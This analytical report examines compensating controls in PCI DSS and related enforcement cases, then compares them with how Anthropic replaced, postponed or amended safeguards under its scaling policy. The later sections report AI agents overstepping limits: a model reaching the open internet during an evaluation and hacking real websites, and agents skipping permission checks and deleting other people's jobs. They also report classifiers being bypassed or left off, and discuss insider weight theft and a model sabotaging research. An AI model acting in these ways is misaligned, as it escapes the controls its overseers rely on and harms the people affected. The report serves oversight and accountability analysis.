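The mix of organizations also changed. Verizon's assessors wrote all the reports in the 2012–2014 data, while six assessment firms, including Verizon, contributed to the 2024 edition. Verizon does not know what share of the world's assessments its data cover and does not claim that they are representative.

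The later samples are also small. The percentages for 2022 and 2023 imply samples of about 34 and 63 organizations, so the rise from 17.6% to 25.4% was a change from 6 organizations to 16. Even if the 63 had been a random sample, the true share for 2023 could plausibly be between 16% and 37%, a range that includes most of the other years in the table. The 2021 figures could come from as few as 18 organizations, and Verizon warned that the low volume of data had weakened that year's statistics. Verizon described use as steady over the lifetime of version 3.2.1 of the standard, which took effect in 2019, and little in the data contradicts this.

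In 2020, the use of compensating controls rose most for control 6.2, which requires organizations to protect their software against known vulnerabilities, mainly by installing vendors' updates. Verizon found that 13.9% of organizations used a compensating control for it. The next largest increases were for three authentication rules, including the one on changing passwords every 90 days. The Asia-Pacific region's share of the data also grew from 9.3% to 23% that year, which Verizon thought had probably raised the rate of full compliance. This change in the sample may also explain part of the overall rise in the use of compensating controls.

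Requirement 6 again ranked first in 2023, with 15.9% of organizations using a compensating control for software updates or change control. Authentication followed with 9.5% and security testing with 7.9%. Only one organization (1.6%) used one for stored data. In its 2015 report, Verizon expected compensating controls for encryption to become less common as the technology grew cheaper and more accessible. The fall from 48% to 1.6% fits that prediction. It is probably too large to be entirely due to the change of method, but the size of the real decline can't be determined from these two figures.

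All the assessments in the 2022 and 2023 data used version 3.2.1, which had no customized approach. The data therefore cannot show whether organizations now use the customized approach where they would once have used a compensating control.

### The council's own counts

PCI SSC has collected some figures from assessment firms. A bar chart in O'Connor and Bloomfield's training slides shows 123 for authentication, 68 for stored card data, 45 for secure systems and 29 for security testing. The chart's only label is "Examples of QSAC Questionnaire" (a QSAC is a Qualified Security Assessor company).

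The slides do not give a unit for the 123, which could be individual compensating controls, assessments that included at least one, or firms that had seen one. The slides also omit the date and the number of firms that answered. The chart uses the requirement names from version 3 of the standard, so the answers probably concern assessments before version 4.0.

Without a total, these counts cannot give a rate, but they are useful for ranking the requirements. Verizon found the most compensating controls for the same four requirements under version 3.2.1. Authentication came first in both lists, but Verizon ranked secure systems and security testing above stored data. This agreement makes it less likely that the pattern is specific to Verizon's clients, though Verizon's assessors may have been among those who answered the questionnaire.

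### Evasion, or rules that old systems cannot meet?

If two-thirds of companies need an exception from a security standard, either many of them are avoiding work or the standard requires things their systems cannot do.

The distribution across requirements mostly favors the second explanation. Companies that wanted to avoid work would presumably seek compensating controls wherever compliance was tedious, as it is for security testing (Requirement 11). In Verizon's separate sample of interim reports for 2014, only 33% of companies met all of Requirement 11, the lowest share for any requirement. Yet only 14% of companies in the final reports used a compensating control for it. Companies used them far more often for authentication and stored data, where an old system may be unable to accept a longer password or encrypt a database. The 14% figure may understate how many companies wanted a compensating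 control for testing, because assessors should not accept one for a scan that a company simply forgot.

When many companies fail to meet the same rule for the same technical reason, the rule may need to change. Under version 2.0 of PCI DSS, companies commonly used compensating controls for the rules on minimum password length, repeated login attempts and lockout times. Verizon was not surprised that PCI SSC revised most of these rules in version 3.0.

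There is also some evidence of evasion. One example is the companies that had not budgeted for change-detection software. Another is the rule on insecure network services, for which 31% of companies used a compensating control. Verizon explained that organizations often struggled with this rule because they did not know which services were running on their systems, but a company can find that out, so it is not a real constraint. The absence of compensating controls under Requirement 7 fits both explanations, because a company trying to avoid a requirement would also need an excuse that an assessor might believe.

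Software updates are the hardest case to classify. Verizon found three main reasons for using compensating controls for updates: technical obstacles to installing them in time, the business risk of installing them, and legacy systems. An update that stops a shop's tills from working is a real obstacle. But "business risk" could also describe a manager's preference not to interrupt sales, and a company with too few technicians may call its backlog a technical obstacle. Because updates have become one of the most common reasons for a compensating control, the old-systems explanation is less convincing for recent years than for 2012–2014, when encryption and passwords dominated.

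A high rate of use therefore does not prove abuse. Verizon regarded it as extra work for the organizations involved, but not as a bad sign in itself. To measure evasion, someone would have to re-examine a sample of worksheets and check whether each company could have met the requirement when it said it could not. Following the same companies over several years would also help, because a steady yearly percentage does not show whether the same companies are renewing their compensating controls or whether they have replaced their old systems while other companies have started using compensating controls.

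## What evidence is there that compensating controls are abused?

Regulators have penalized many companies that claimed security controls they did not have, but few of the published cases involve a compensating control. The clearest is a 2021 New York settlement. There is less evidence from the payment-card industry, because compensating control worksheets are confidential and outsiders rarely learn which controls an assessor accepted.

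A company can abuse a compensating control in four ways. The mail-order company with six-character mainframe passwords could:

- cite a false constraint, by writing that longer passwords would mean rewriting 40 programs when its programmers know that two would do
- offer a weak substitute, such as an account lockout, that it knows will not stop a thief with a copy of the password file
- keep a temporary measure indefinitely, by renewing the gateway every year with no real plan to retire the mainframe
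- claim a control that does not exist, by describing a gateway it never installed.

All four can also result from carelessness. The programmers may sincerely believe that all 40 programs need rewriting because nobody has checked.

A missing control, such as a gateway, is the easiest abuse to prove, since an investigator only has to look for it. The investigator would need to understand the old programs said to prevent compliance to expose a false constraint. Whether a substitute is too weak is partly a matter of opinion. Published cases therefore probably overstate how common missing controls are compared with false constraints.

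### Enforcement cases

The table lists cases from New York's financial regulator and the US Department of Justice, and the kind of abuse each case most resembles. "Allegedly" marks settlements in which the organization did not admit the facts.

| Organization | Date and payment | What happened | Kind of abuse | Was a compensating control involved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Securities | April 2021, $3 million | Relied on unapproved access controls that the regulator did not consider equivalent | Weak substitute | Yes |
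| First Unum and Paul Revere | 2021, $1.8 million | Certified compliance with multi-factor authentication only partly in place | Claimed control that did not exist | No |
| Penn State | October 2024, $1.25 million | Allegedly misstated when it would add missing controls, and did not pursue its plans | Temporary gap that stayed open | No |
| MORSECORP | March 2025, $4.6 million | Reported a security score of 104 when a consultant put it at −142 | Claimed controls that did not exist | No, but its email host had to meet an equivalent standard |
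| Healthplex | August 2025, $2 million | Did not restore multi-factor authentication after changing email systems | Missing control | No |
| Georgia Tech | September 2025, $875,000 | Allegedly reported a score for an environment that did not exist | Claimed controls that did not exist | No |
| LOGZONE | June 2026, $507,144 | Reported a score of 110; government assessors gave it −170 | Claimed controls that did not exist | No |

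### New York: substitutes that nobody approved

New York's rule requires multi-factor authentication or an equivalent control that the company's CISO has approved in writing. National Securities Corporation, a licensed insurer, did not finish introducing multi-factor authentication until August 2020 and relied on other access controls in the meantime. *Two Settlements Show NYDFS' Hidden Power to Use Other States' Breach Laws* (Fleischer-Black, 2021) reports that the CISO had not approved these controls in writing and that the regulator found they were not equivalent. The company had nevertheless certified its compliance for 2018.

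Attackers succeeded at least four times between 2018 and 2020. In the last incident, they had access to an email account for six weeks and the company lost $400,000.

This is direct evidence of a weak substitute, but it has limits. The $3 million penalty was not only for the weak substitute, because it also covered two breaches that National Securities had not reported to the regulator. Fleischer-Black does not describe the substitute controls, so it is hard to judge how far they fell short. The company may not have chosen them as a substitute at all, since they could have been controls it already had, which its lawyers later presented as an alternative.

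Some lawyers also thought the regulator had read its own rule too broadly. BCLP's *NYDFS Imposes Heavy Fine and Adopts Expansive View of Multi-Factor Authentication Requirements* (2021) points out that the rule then covered individuals who accessed a company's internal network from an external one, but the regulator also applied it to outside software applications. National Securities had more than 60 such applications. If the law firm is right, the company had less to compensate for than the regulator believed. But three of the four known incidents involved email accounts, and BCLP reports that the company did not begin adding multi-factor authentication to its email until more than a year after the rule took effect in March 2018.

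The settlement made written approval more important for other companies. Debevoise's *Effective Access Controls, Timely Breach Notification and Other Takeaways* (2021) advised them to use multi-factor authentication for everyone with remote access, including outside contractors, or to confirm that someone had approved any compensating control.

In the other New York cases, the companies seem to have had no substitute. First Unum and Paul Revere, two life insurers that shared a security program, had added multi-factor authentication to only part of their email system when attackers took over accounts in 2018. The regulator alleged that they had no equivalent controls either, according to Nixon Peabody's *NYDFS agrees to $1.8 million data breach settlement with two life insurers* (2021). By the time of another attack in 2019, they had introduced multi-factor authentication but had accidentally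 allowed too many network addresses to bypass it, which could also happen with the shop chain's address filter.

Linklaters' *NYDFS to covered entities* suggests that the regulator might have tolerated the delay and the configuration mistake, but not the certificates the insurers signed. The law firm thought the insurers should instead have declined to certify and written down their plans for compliance.

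Later cases are similar. National Law Review (2023) reported that an insurance agency had neither full multi-factor authentication nor an approved equivalent. Healthplex, a dental insurance administrator, had used multi-factor authentication for email but did not set it up again after moving to a new system, according to Pillsbury's *NYDFS Penalty Cybersecurity Regs*.

The regulator has also described abuse in general terms. Kennedys' *NYDFS issues new guidance on required use of MFA* (2021) summarizes the regulator's guidance on what causes gaps in multi-factor authentication (MFA). In some incidents, companies had granted too many exceptions or made them permanent, for example because a senior manager refused to use MFA. This is probably the closest the New York evidence comes to a false constraint, since the manager could have used MFA.

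At a webinar in February 2026, the regulator's staff still listed waivers from multifactor authentication for senior leaders among the most common failures, according to Paul Hastings' *NYDFS Offers Suggestions on Multifactor Authentication Implementation* (2026). The regulator now expects companies to have a written reason for a substitute, based on a recent risk assessment, and to tailor the substitute to the system.

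The guidance also stated that 64% of the companies that reported a cybersecurity incident between January 2020 and July 2021 had some gap in multi-factor authentication. These gaps included forgotten legacy systems and slow rollouts, so the figure does not measure how many companies abused an exception. It also does not show whether the gaps led to incidents, because the regulator did not say what share of companies without an incident had similar gaps.

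### Defense contracts: scores that did not match the systems

The False Claims Act lets the US government recover money from contractors that knowingly submit false claims for payment. Private whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what it recovers. Many defense contractors must implement a set of NIST security controls and report a score between −203 and 110 for how fully they have done so. A false score can make a contractor's claim for payment false.

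MORSECORP, a contractor for the Army and Air Force, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, a consultant told the company that its score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the score until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. MORSECORP admitted these facts, so this case is stronger evidence than most of the other settlements.

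One part of the case resembles a weak substitute. MORSECORP used an outside company to host its email. The rules allowed the host to meet security requirements equivalent to a federal baseline for cloud services, rather than the baseline itself, but MORSECORP did not ensure that the host met them.

Penn State told the Defense Department that some controls were missing, but it allegedly misrepresented when it would implement them and did not pursue its plans to do so, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *The Pennsylvania State University Agrees to Pay $1.25M*. The allegations covered 15 contracts or subcontracts from 2018 to 2023. It is easy to promise a later fix if nobody checks the date, which helps to explain why the Defense Department's newer certification program cancels a contractor's conditional status after 180 days.

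The U.S. Department of Justice's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000* describes the government's allegation that a Georgia Tech laboratory doing sensitive cyber-defense research had no anti-virus tools on its computers until December 2021. The government also alleged that a score of 98, supposedly for the whole campus, came from a "fictitious" environment, and that no campus-wide computer system existed. The settlement did not determine liability.

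LOGZONE gave itself a perfect score of 110 in October 2021. In February 2024, government assessors gave it −170, which is 280 points lower on a scale that spans 313 points. Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement* (2026) notes that the government's assessment led to this case, whereas current or former employees started the cases against MORSECORP, Georgia Tech and Honeywell Aerospace. Honeywell agreed in September 2026 to pay about $2 million over alleged failures on one of its networks, without a finding of liability. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* also describes the claims against LOGZONE as allegations only.

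According to Shumaker, the Justice Department recovered more than $52 million from nine cybersecurity settlements in the 2025 fiscal year. This total covers cybersecurity in general and doesn't separate out false or weak compensating controls. It is also a poor guide to how common false claims are, because most cases depend on an employee who knows about the problem and is willing to report it.

These cases are more relevant to merchants that assess themselves than to those with an outside assessor. A small online shop that fills in its own questionnaire could write "In Place with CCW" with as little scrutiny as LOGZONE had in 2021. An outside assessor makes such a claim harder to sustain but can also be deceived, a risk that the assessor's independence does not reduce. In December 2025, US prosecutors charged a contractor's senior manager over a cloud platform used by the Army and other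 agencies. GSA OIG's *Senior Manager Government Contractor Charged Cybersecurity Fraud Scheme* describes allegations that she obstructed federal auditors and falsely claimed that the platform had the required controls. She allegedly also told others to hide the true state of the system from outside assessors during tests in 2020 and 2021, according to Foley's *DOJ Charges Former Executive in Criminal Case Alleging Cybersecurity Compliance Fraud*.

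None of the cases in the table centered on a false claim that a constraint prevented compliance. To find such a case, somebody would have to establish what the company's equipment could do when the company said it could not comply. Audits of the technical feasibility exceptions that electric utilities receive under NERC's rules could provide this evidence, because a utility must explain why its equipment cannot meet the requirement. The auditors would have to test the equipment, because counting the exceptions would show only how often utilities ask for them.

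### Breaches at companies that had passed

Three famous breaches are often cited as evidence that payment-card assessments are unreliable.

CardSystems Solutions, a payment processor, passed an assessment in 2004 under Visa's security program, a forerunner of PCI DSS. The following year it emerged that intruders had gained access to systems with data on about 40 million cards. CardSystems had been storing unencrypted card data that the rules barred it from keeping. Merrick Bank, which said the breach had cost it about $16 million, sued the assessment firm Savvis in 2008 for wrongly certifying CardSystems.

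Heartland Payment Systems, another processor, passed an assessment in April 2008 and announced a breach in January 2009. Thieves had exploited a flaw in a web application and taken data on about 130 million cards. In 2018, two of Heartland's insurers sued its assessment firm, Trustwave, to recover the $30 million they had paid out.

The retailer Target passed its PCI DSS assessment in September 2013. Attackers then got into its network with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor and took about 40 million card numbers in November and December. Two banks sued Target and the security company Trustwave in March 2014 but soon withdrew the suit.

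The usual public accounts attribute these thefts to forbidden data, a flawed application and a stolen login, not to a compensating control. The full assessment reports are confidential, so a compensating control may have been in place without anyone mentioning it. Based on the public evidence, though, the three cases are relevant only to how reliable assessments are.

They are ambiguous even on that question. A company can pass an assessment and then stop following the rules, or its assessor can miss something. A lawsuit might establish which happened, but an allegation in a complaint does not.

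### Was no breached company compliant?

In 2015, Verizon reported that in ten years of investigations, its forensics team had never found a company that was compliant when it was breached. Verizon's *2017 Payment Security Report* repeated the finding for nearly 300 payment-card breaches between 2010 and 2016. If this is right, companies like Heartland and Target had either fallen out of compliance since their assessments or should never have passed them.

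In 2017, Verizon compared five years of interim assessments of its ordinary clients. In the lowest year, 11.1% were fully compliant. If breached companies had been compliant just as often, the chance of finding no compliant companies among 300 would be 0.889³⁰⁰, which is far less than one in a trillion, so the finding is not a coincidence. Either compliance offers a lot of protection, or investigators judge breached companies differently from how assessors judge ordinary ones.

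Investigators probably find failures that assessors would miss. An assessor has to cover the whole standard, typically in a week or two according to Verizon, and often checks only a sample of systems. An investigator arrives after the theft, knows which systems the intruder used, and works backwards from there. Suppose that a shop chain and a competitor both forgot to remove a former employee's account, and an intruder used the one at the shop chain. The investigator will find that account and record a failure, but the competitor's assessor may never select the other account for testing.

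The problem is made worse by the standard for "fully compliant", which a company misses if it fails any one of PCI DSS's hundreds of controls. Verizon found in 2015 that only 28.6% of companies were still fully compliant less than a year after passing. So an investigator who examined companies at random, with no breach to explain, would also find most of them non-compliant.

One comparison is more informative because it concerns a single requirement. Investigators found that 80.1% of breached companies did not comply with Requirement 3, which covers stored card data. Among Verizon's ordinary assessment clients in 2016, only 23% failed that requirement at the interim assessment. About a fifth of the breached companies met it, so investigators were not automatically failing companies on every requirement. The gap is large enough that poor protection of stored data probably makes a card breach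 more likely. Hindsight could explain some of the gap, since an investigator who knows that thieves took card numbers will look very closely at how the company stored them. The breached companies may also have differed from Verizon's assessment clients in size and resources.

Taken literally, the finding means that Verizon never investigated a breach at a company that met every requirement, either as written or with a valid compensating control. But an investigator may reject a compensating control that an assessor accepted, precisely because an intruder got past it. The company would then be classed as non-compliant, and the breach would not count against compensating controls. Verizon did not publish how often investigators rejected controls that assessors had accepted.

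Verizon also has an interest in the finding, because it sells compliance assessments. It cited the finding as evidence that PCI DSS compliance is important, although it acknowledged elsewhere that passing an assessment does not mean a company's systems are secure.

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

A randomized trial on industrial pollution in India provides the best evidence on whether auditors become lenient when the companies they audit choose and pay them.

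Factories in the state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report them to the environmental regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, divided 473 factories at random into two groups. The 240 factories in the control group continued to choose and pay their auditors. For the other 233, the researchers changed several things at once:

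- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent other staff to repeat some of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

In the control group, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, as one might expect if the auditors had made them up to let the factories pass. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The factories then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they could no longer count on a favorable report.

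This is strong evidence that the way auditors are hired and paid can corrupt their reports. The trial also introduced repeat measurements and bonuses for accuracy, so payment by the client may not have been the only cause. An assigned auditor with a fixed fee might still have cut corners if nobody had checked the results.

Emissions audits in Gujarat also differ greatly from payment-card assessments. PCI SSC can remove an assessment firm's qualification, and an assessor who overlooks a serious weakness risks a lawsuit like the one against Savvis, so there is reason to expect less outright fabrication. But a generous judgement about a compensating control is hard to prove wrong, whereas someone else can check a false emissions reading.

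*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) similarly found, across nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at suppliers, that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid. The study was observational, so suppliers that paid for their own audits may have differed in other ways. Neither study measured security assessments. A comparable trial would need a second assessor to retest a random sample of compensating controls without knowing the original results.

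### When the substitute is better than the rule

A compensating control can protect a company better than the original requirement would. The mail-order company's gateway, for example, protects accounts better than the eight-character passwords that PCI DSS accepts on old systems.

The required safeguard can also fail. Residential Mortgage Services, which paid a $1.5 million penalty in New York in March 2021, had multi-factor authentication when an attacker broke into an employee's email. Fleischer-Black recounts that the employee clicked on a fraudulent email and approved a login request on her phone, then three more that evening. She rejected a fifth the next morning and called the IT department. If the company had allowed only its own computers to open the mailbox, the attacker would probably have failed even with her approvals. The regulator's reasons for the penalty included the company's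 poor investigation and late notification, but not a lack of multi-factor authentication.

The enforcement cases are also consistent with Verizon's impression that compensating controls rarely save effort. A compensating control requires a worksheet, tests and an annual review, and an honest worksheet draws attention to the missing safeguard. A company that wants to avoid work can instead leave the safeguard out and report that it is there, as MORSECORP did.

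The greater danger may be a company that completes the worksheet for a constraint it could have removed, and finds an assessor who asks few questions. Its attestation would have the same box ticked as that of a company with a good compensating control.

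## When have AI developers replaced or postponed a required safeguard?

A merchant that cannot meet a PCI DSS requirement has to persuade an assessor and a bank, neither of which wrote the requirement. An AI developer has more freedom because it writes and publishes its own safety framework, a policy that sets out which safeguards it requires at each level of model capability. It also decides whether a model has reached a given level and whether the safeguards are good enough, and it can change the policy. Some laws now bind developers too, but the cases below concern the companies' own decisions.

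Nearly all of these cases come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. This may be because Anthropic discloses more, not because it makes more exceptions. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) noted that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), an often critical commentary, credited the company with voluntarily disclosing alarming information.

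### What Anthropic's framework required

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The version that matters most here is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force from May 2025 to February 2026. It linked safeguards to "capability thresholds". A model crossed one of these thresholds if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such a model needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which consisted of two standards:

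- Under the deployment standard, the model's safeguards had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse.
- Under the security standard, Anthropic had to protect the model's weights against theft by most attackers. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's filters.

Anthropic's staff wrote a report arguing that the safeguards were sufficient. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, made the decision. They then shared it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management that Anthropic consults on policy changes. Anthropic also promised that about once a year an outside reviewer would check whether it had followed its procedures, but not whether its safeguards worked.

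Anthropic first used its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not established that the model needed them, but could no longer rule out that it did. The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of harmful material. At first, they covered only biological weapons.

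Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, replaced this policy in February 2026. It introduced regular Risk Reports and a "roadmap" of safety goals. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July (Anthropic, 2026).

### Vetting users instead of filtering them

A classifier cannot tell a vaccine researcher from a terrorist if both ask the same question about a virus. Anthropic anticipated this problem in a non-binding plan from October 2024 for its future ASL-3 safeguards, under which it would assess whether a partner was trustworthy and whether the intended use was beneficial. Anthropic (2026) wrote on its policy updates page that this vetting would "act as a compensating control when a partner's use-case requires adjusting" the standard safeguards.

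Anthropic did not define the term, but its meaning is close to the one in PCI DSS. The partner's work is the obstacle to using the filter, and vetting is supposed to make up for the filter's absence.

Version 2.2 contained a stricter form of the same idea but did not use the term. Anthropic could give trusted users access to a model with reduced safeguards if it set criteria for doing so and demonstrated that "an alternative set of controls will provide equivalent levels of assurance". The policy suggested combining vetting, secure access, monitoring, log retention and incident response plans.

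Anthropic offered exemptions to organizations it already had a relationship with. It checked that each one was legitimate, had basic security and had followed the usage policy. Approved organizations were exempt only from certain classifier actions. Anthropic continued to monitor their use and could turn the classifiers back on if it found misuse.

Suppose a vaccine laboratory receives such an exemption, and a student there asks the model how to make a virus more dangerous. The classifier would have blocked the answer. Vetting makes the laboratory less likely to employ such a student, and monitoring may detect the conversation afterwards, but neither stops the student from getting the answer. Anthropic acknowledged that its offline monitoring can be more thorough than a real-time filter but cannot intervene immediately. Whether vetting and monitoring give assurance "equivalent" to the classifier's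 depends on how often vetted organizations employ someone dangerous, which nobody can estimate well.

Anthropic continued the practice under version 3 of its policy. Its first report under that version, the *Risk Report* (2026) for February, lists "manual vetting of users with classifier guard exemptions" among the protections against weapons misuse.

### Interim measures

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed interim measures when a model needed ASL-3 protections that weren't ready. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve measures that provided "the same level of assurance" as the relevant ASL-3 standard but were faster or simpler to implement. For example, Anthropic might block some responses, hand requests in a dangerous field to a less capable model, or make automated monitoring more sensitive. If the unmet standard was for security,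 it might store the model's weights in an isolated, single-purpose network.

When several measures were safe enough, Anthropic would choose the one that changed its customers' experience least. If no interim measure was adequate, it would withdraw the model until the deployment standard was in place, or delete the weights if it could not secure them. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until Anthropic had met the security standard. Anthropic expected these stronger restrictions to be rare because interim measures were available.

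That expectation relied heavily on the phrase "same level of assurance". A measure that takes a week to build is seldom as good as one that takes six months; otherwise the company would have chosen it in the first place. The policy set no deadline for replacing an interim measure, and the two executives who approved it only had to share their plan with the board and the trust.

### Mythos Preview: fewer users instead of more filters

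In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes it as the company's most capable model to date. Under a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organizations access so that they could find and fix flaws in their software.

Anthropic kept the model from general release until it had better safeguards, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is. In June, the company released a successor in two versions. Anthropic described Claude Fable 5 as the version for general use, with additional safeguards that block work in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 was available by invitation.

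Access limits replaced filters for about two months, but the filters were probably not a *required* safeguard. Version 2.2 had no threshold for hacking. It only listed "cyber operations" as a capability to keep assessing, perhaps with tiered access or a phased release. The February 2026 Risk Report names the four categories of risk in version 3.0, and hacking is not one of them. Anthropic therefore seems to have done more than its framework required. But the framework had a gap, because it included no written threshold for the danger that kept the model off the market. thezvi found it odd that the August report still did not treat cyber risks as a core threat.

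A restricted release protects the public only if outsiders cannot get access. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software use a model directly, and had used models for purposes outside their assigned work. The Next Web reported that the flaw had been open for several weeks and, for about two of them, gave access to Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same day. Nobody took model weights or customer data. Anthropic reviewed the logs and considered the risk low. thezvi agreed that weapons work was unlikely, but worried more that someone might have used the access to train a competing model.

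Outside testers also need models with fewer filters, because they cannot measure how well a model hacks if a classifier stops it. Isolation from the internet then has to provide much of the protection that the missing safeguards would have provided. That isolation failed in 2026. According to thezvi, a model had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times during one evaluation, including three incidents in which it hacked real websites, and Anthropic noticed only in a later review. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, says the reported incidents occurred in other organizations' environments. The company therefore asked everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices. Until then, testers had been working with reduced safeguards without this particular commitment.

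### Eleven months without the biological filters

Nobody had approved the largest known gap in Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards for the people it covered. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August *Risk Report* (2026), and The Next Web reported the details.

AI developers pay large numbers of people to talk to their models and judge the answers, and use the results in training. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards began in May 2025, but until April 2026 the biological classifiers did not run on any of the traffic from its platforms for this work. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, or roughly 2,700 each on average. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the model rather than only rate prepared answers.

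The cause was a software flag that Anthropic had intended only for internal use. The classifiers did not block anything on traffic that carried the flag. The flag also switched off logging, so harmful requests never reached the systems that staff use to review them. Logging was the main way to notice that the classifiers were not blocking requests, and Anthropic might have found the problem within weeks if it had stayed on.

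The only obvious substitute was vetting, which outside vendors did. According to Anthropic, many vendors screened applicants too loosely to stop "even CB-1 threat actors", its label for one class of people who might seek chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic thought such a person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors before April 2026, and a job testing the model's defenses would have been enough.

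In its February Risk Report, Anthropic cited its manual vetting of exempt users as a protection and rated the risk of misuse for known types of weapon "very low but not negligible". At the time, tens of thousands of contractors whom it had not vetted were using its models without the classifiers. Anthropic has since conceded that it had not considered its human feedback platforms as a source of risk, and has raised its rating for February to "low".

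After finding the gap, Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message that people had sent during the eleven months and flag harmful biological content. The results were:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same systems | 757 |
| Contractors deliberately testing the safeguards | 378 |
| Other contractors | 62 |
| Total rated high risk | 1,197 |

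Staff read all 62 transcripts in the smallest group and 30 chosen at random from the deliberate tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served a harmless or a harmful purpose. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short, and the company believes that building a biological weapon would take repeated help over a long period.

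The review is reassuring but limited. Reading the flagged transcripts can show whether the model raised false alarms, but it cannot show how many harmful conversations the model missed. The review also cannot substitute for the missing filter, because it took place after the contractors had their answers. If one of them had obtained something dangerous in June 2025, the review would have revealed it about a year later.

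Anthropic concluded more broadly that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". thezvi thought this was the right concern. If someone claimed to have bypassed the classifiers, he would now consider it quite possible that they had found a route where the classifiers were not running.

The August report contains a smaller example of the same kind. An employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an open-ended job to an agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, and because of old instructions these skipped the usual permission checks and also ran without monitoring. Anthropic discovered the problem after an agent deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident. The company admitted that its monitoring still did not cover all employees. By the end of August, it had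 extended monitoring to most other internal use of agents and was building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

### Changing the requirement

An AI developer that falls short of its own framework can amend it, whereas a merchant cannot change PCI DSS. Anthropic has done this and keeps a public record of each version. Version 2.2 of its framework required the board to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and required the company to publish them before they took effect.

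The amendment most open to dispute took effect on 14 May 2025, in the same month that Anthropic activated ASL-3. It narrowed the security standard's coverage of employees who might steal model weights. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled engineer working for a foreign intelligence service. The amendment excluded any insider who was either sophisticated or compromised by a state.

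Anthropic classed any insider as "sophisticated", regardless of skill at espionage, if they had standing access to the systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. The standard still covered "basic" insiders, who could not get access even on request, but it no longer required protection against the employees best placed to steal the weights.

Anthropic gave a reason for each of the two dangers that ASL-3 security was meant to address. For weapons, it worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that reliably defeats the safeguards, than from theft. Relatively few employees could steal the weights, so they did not change the risk much. For models that automate AI research, the main danger was that a model would sabotage the company's work from inside,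 which does not require theft.

The argument about research is sound but limited. The argument about weapons is weaker, because what a thief does with the weights matters more than how many thieves there are. A single employee could publish the weights, and anyone with suitable computers could then run the model. Elsewhere in the same policy, Anthropic acknowledged that people could probably remove a model's safeguards easily if its weights were released. The argument about weapons is stronger when the thief keeps the weights or sells them to one buyer.

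Anthropic still protected the weights after the amendment. Its ASL-3 measures included limits on how much data could leave its network and a rule that two people must authorize certain actions, both of which should hinder a dishonest employee. But Anthropic no longer had to show that such measures were enough to stop one. The timing raises the suspicion that it narrowed the standard because it could not meet the old one before the launch of Claude Opus 4, but the timing alone cannot prove this, and the company's changelog does not give this reason.

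Other amendments also relaxed or removed a commitment:

| Date | Earlier rule | New rule | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full evaluations at three-month intervals | Six-month intervals | Teams had favored frequent tests over thorough ones |
| October 2024 | Stronger safeguards once a model could copy and sustain itself | More testing at that point | The ability, at the level first chosen, did not call for ASL-3 |
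| March 2025 | Define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one | Reconsider all thresholds at each upgrade | Dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| May 2026 | A threshold for models that "significantly help" to create novel weapons | A threshold for models that "functionally substitute" for scarce experts | To match the threat more closely |

Anthropic made the first change after a small breach of its own policy. In October 2024, it disclosed that its latest evaluations had finished three days late, and that some had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It thought the delay had improved the tests, and it doubled the interval between evaluations from three months to six. This may well have been sensible, since a rushed evaluation can miss a dangerous ability. But PCI DSS doesn't allow an online shop that misses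 a quarterly scan to switch to scanning twice a year.

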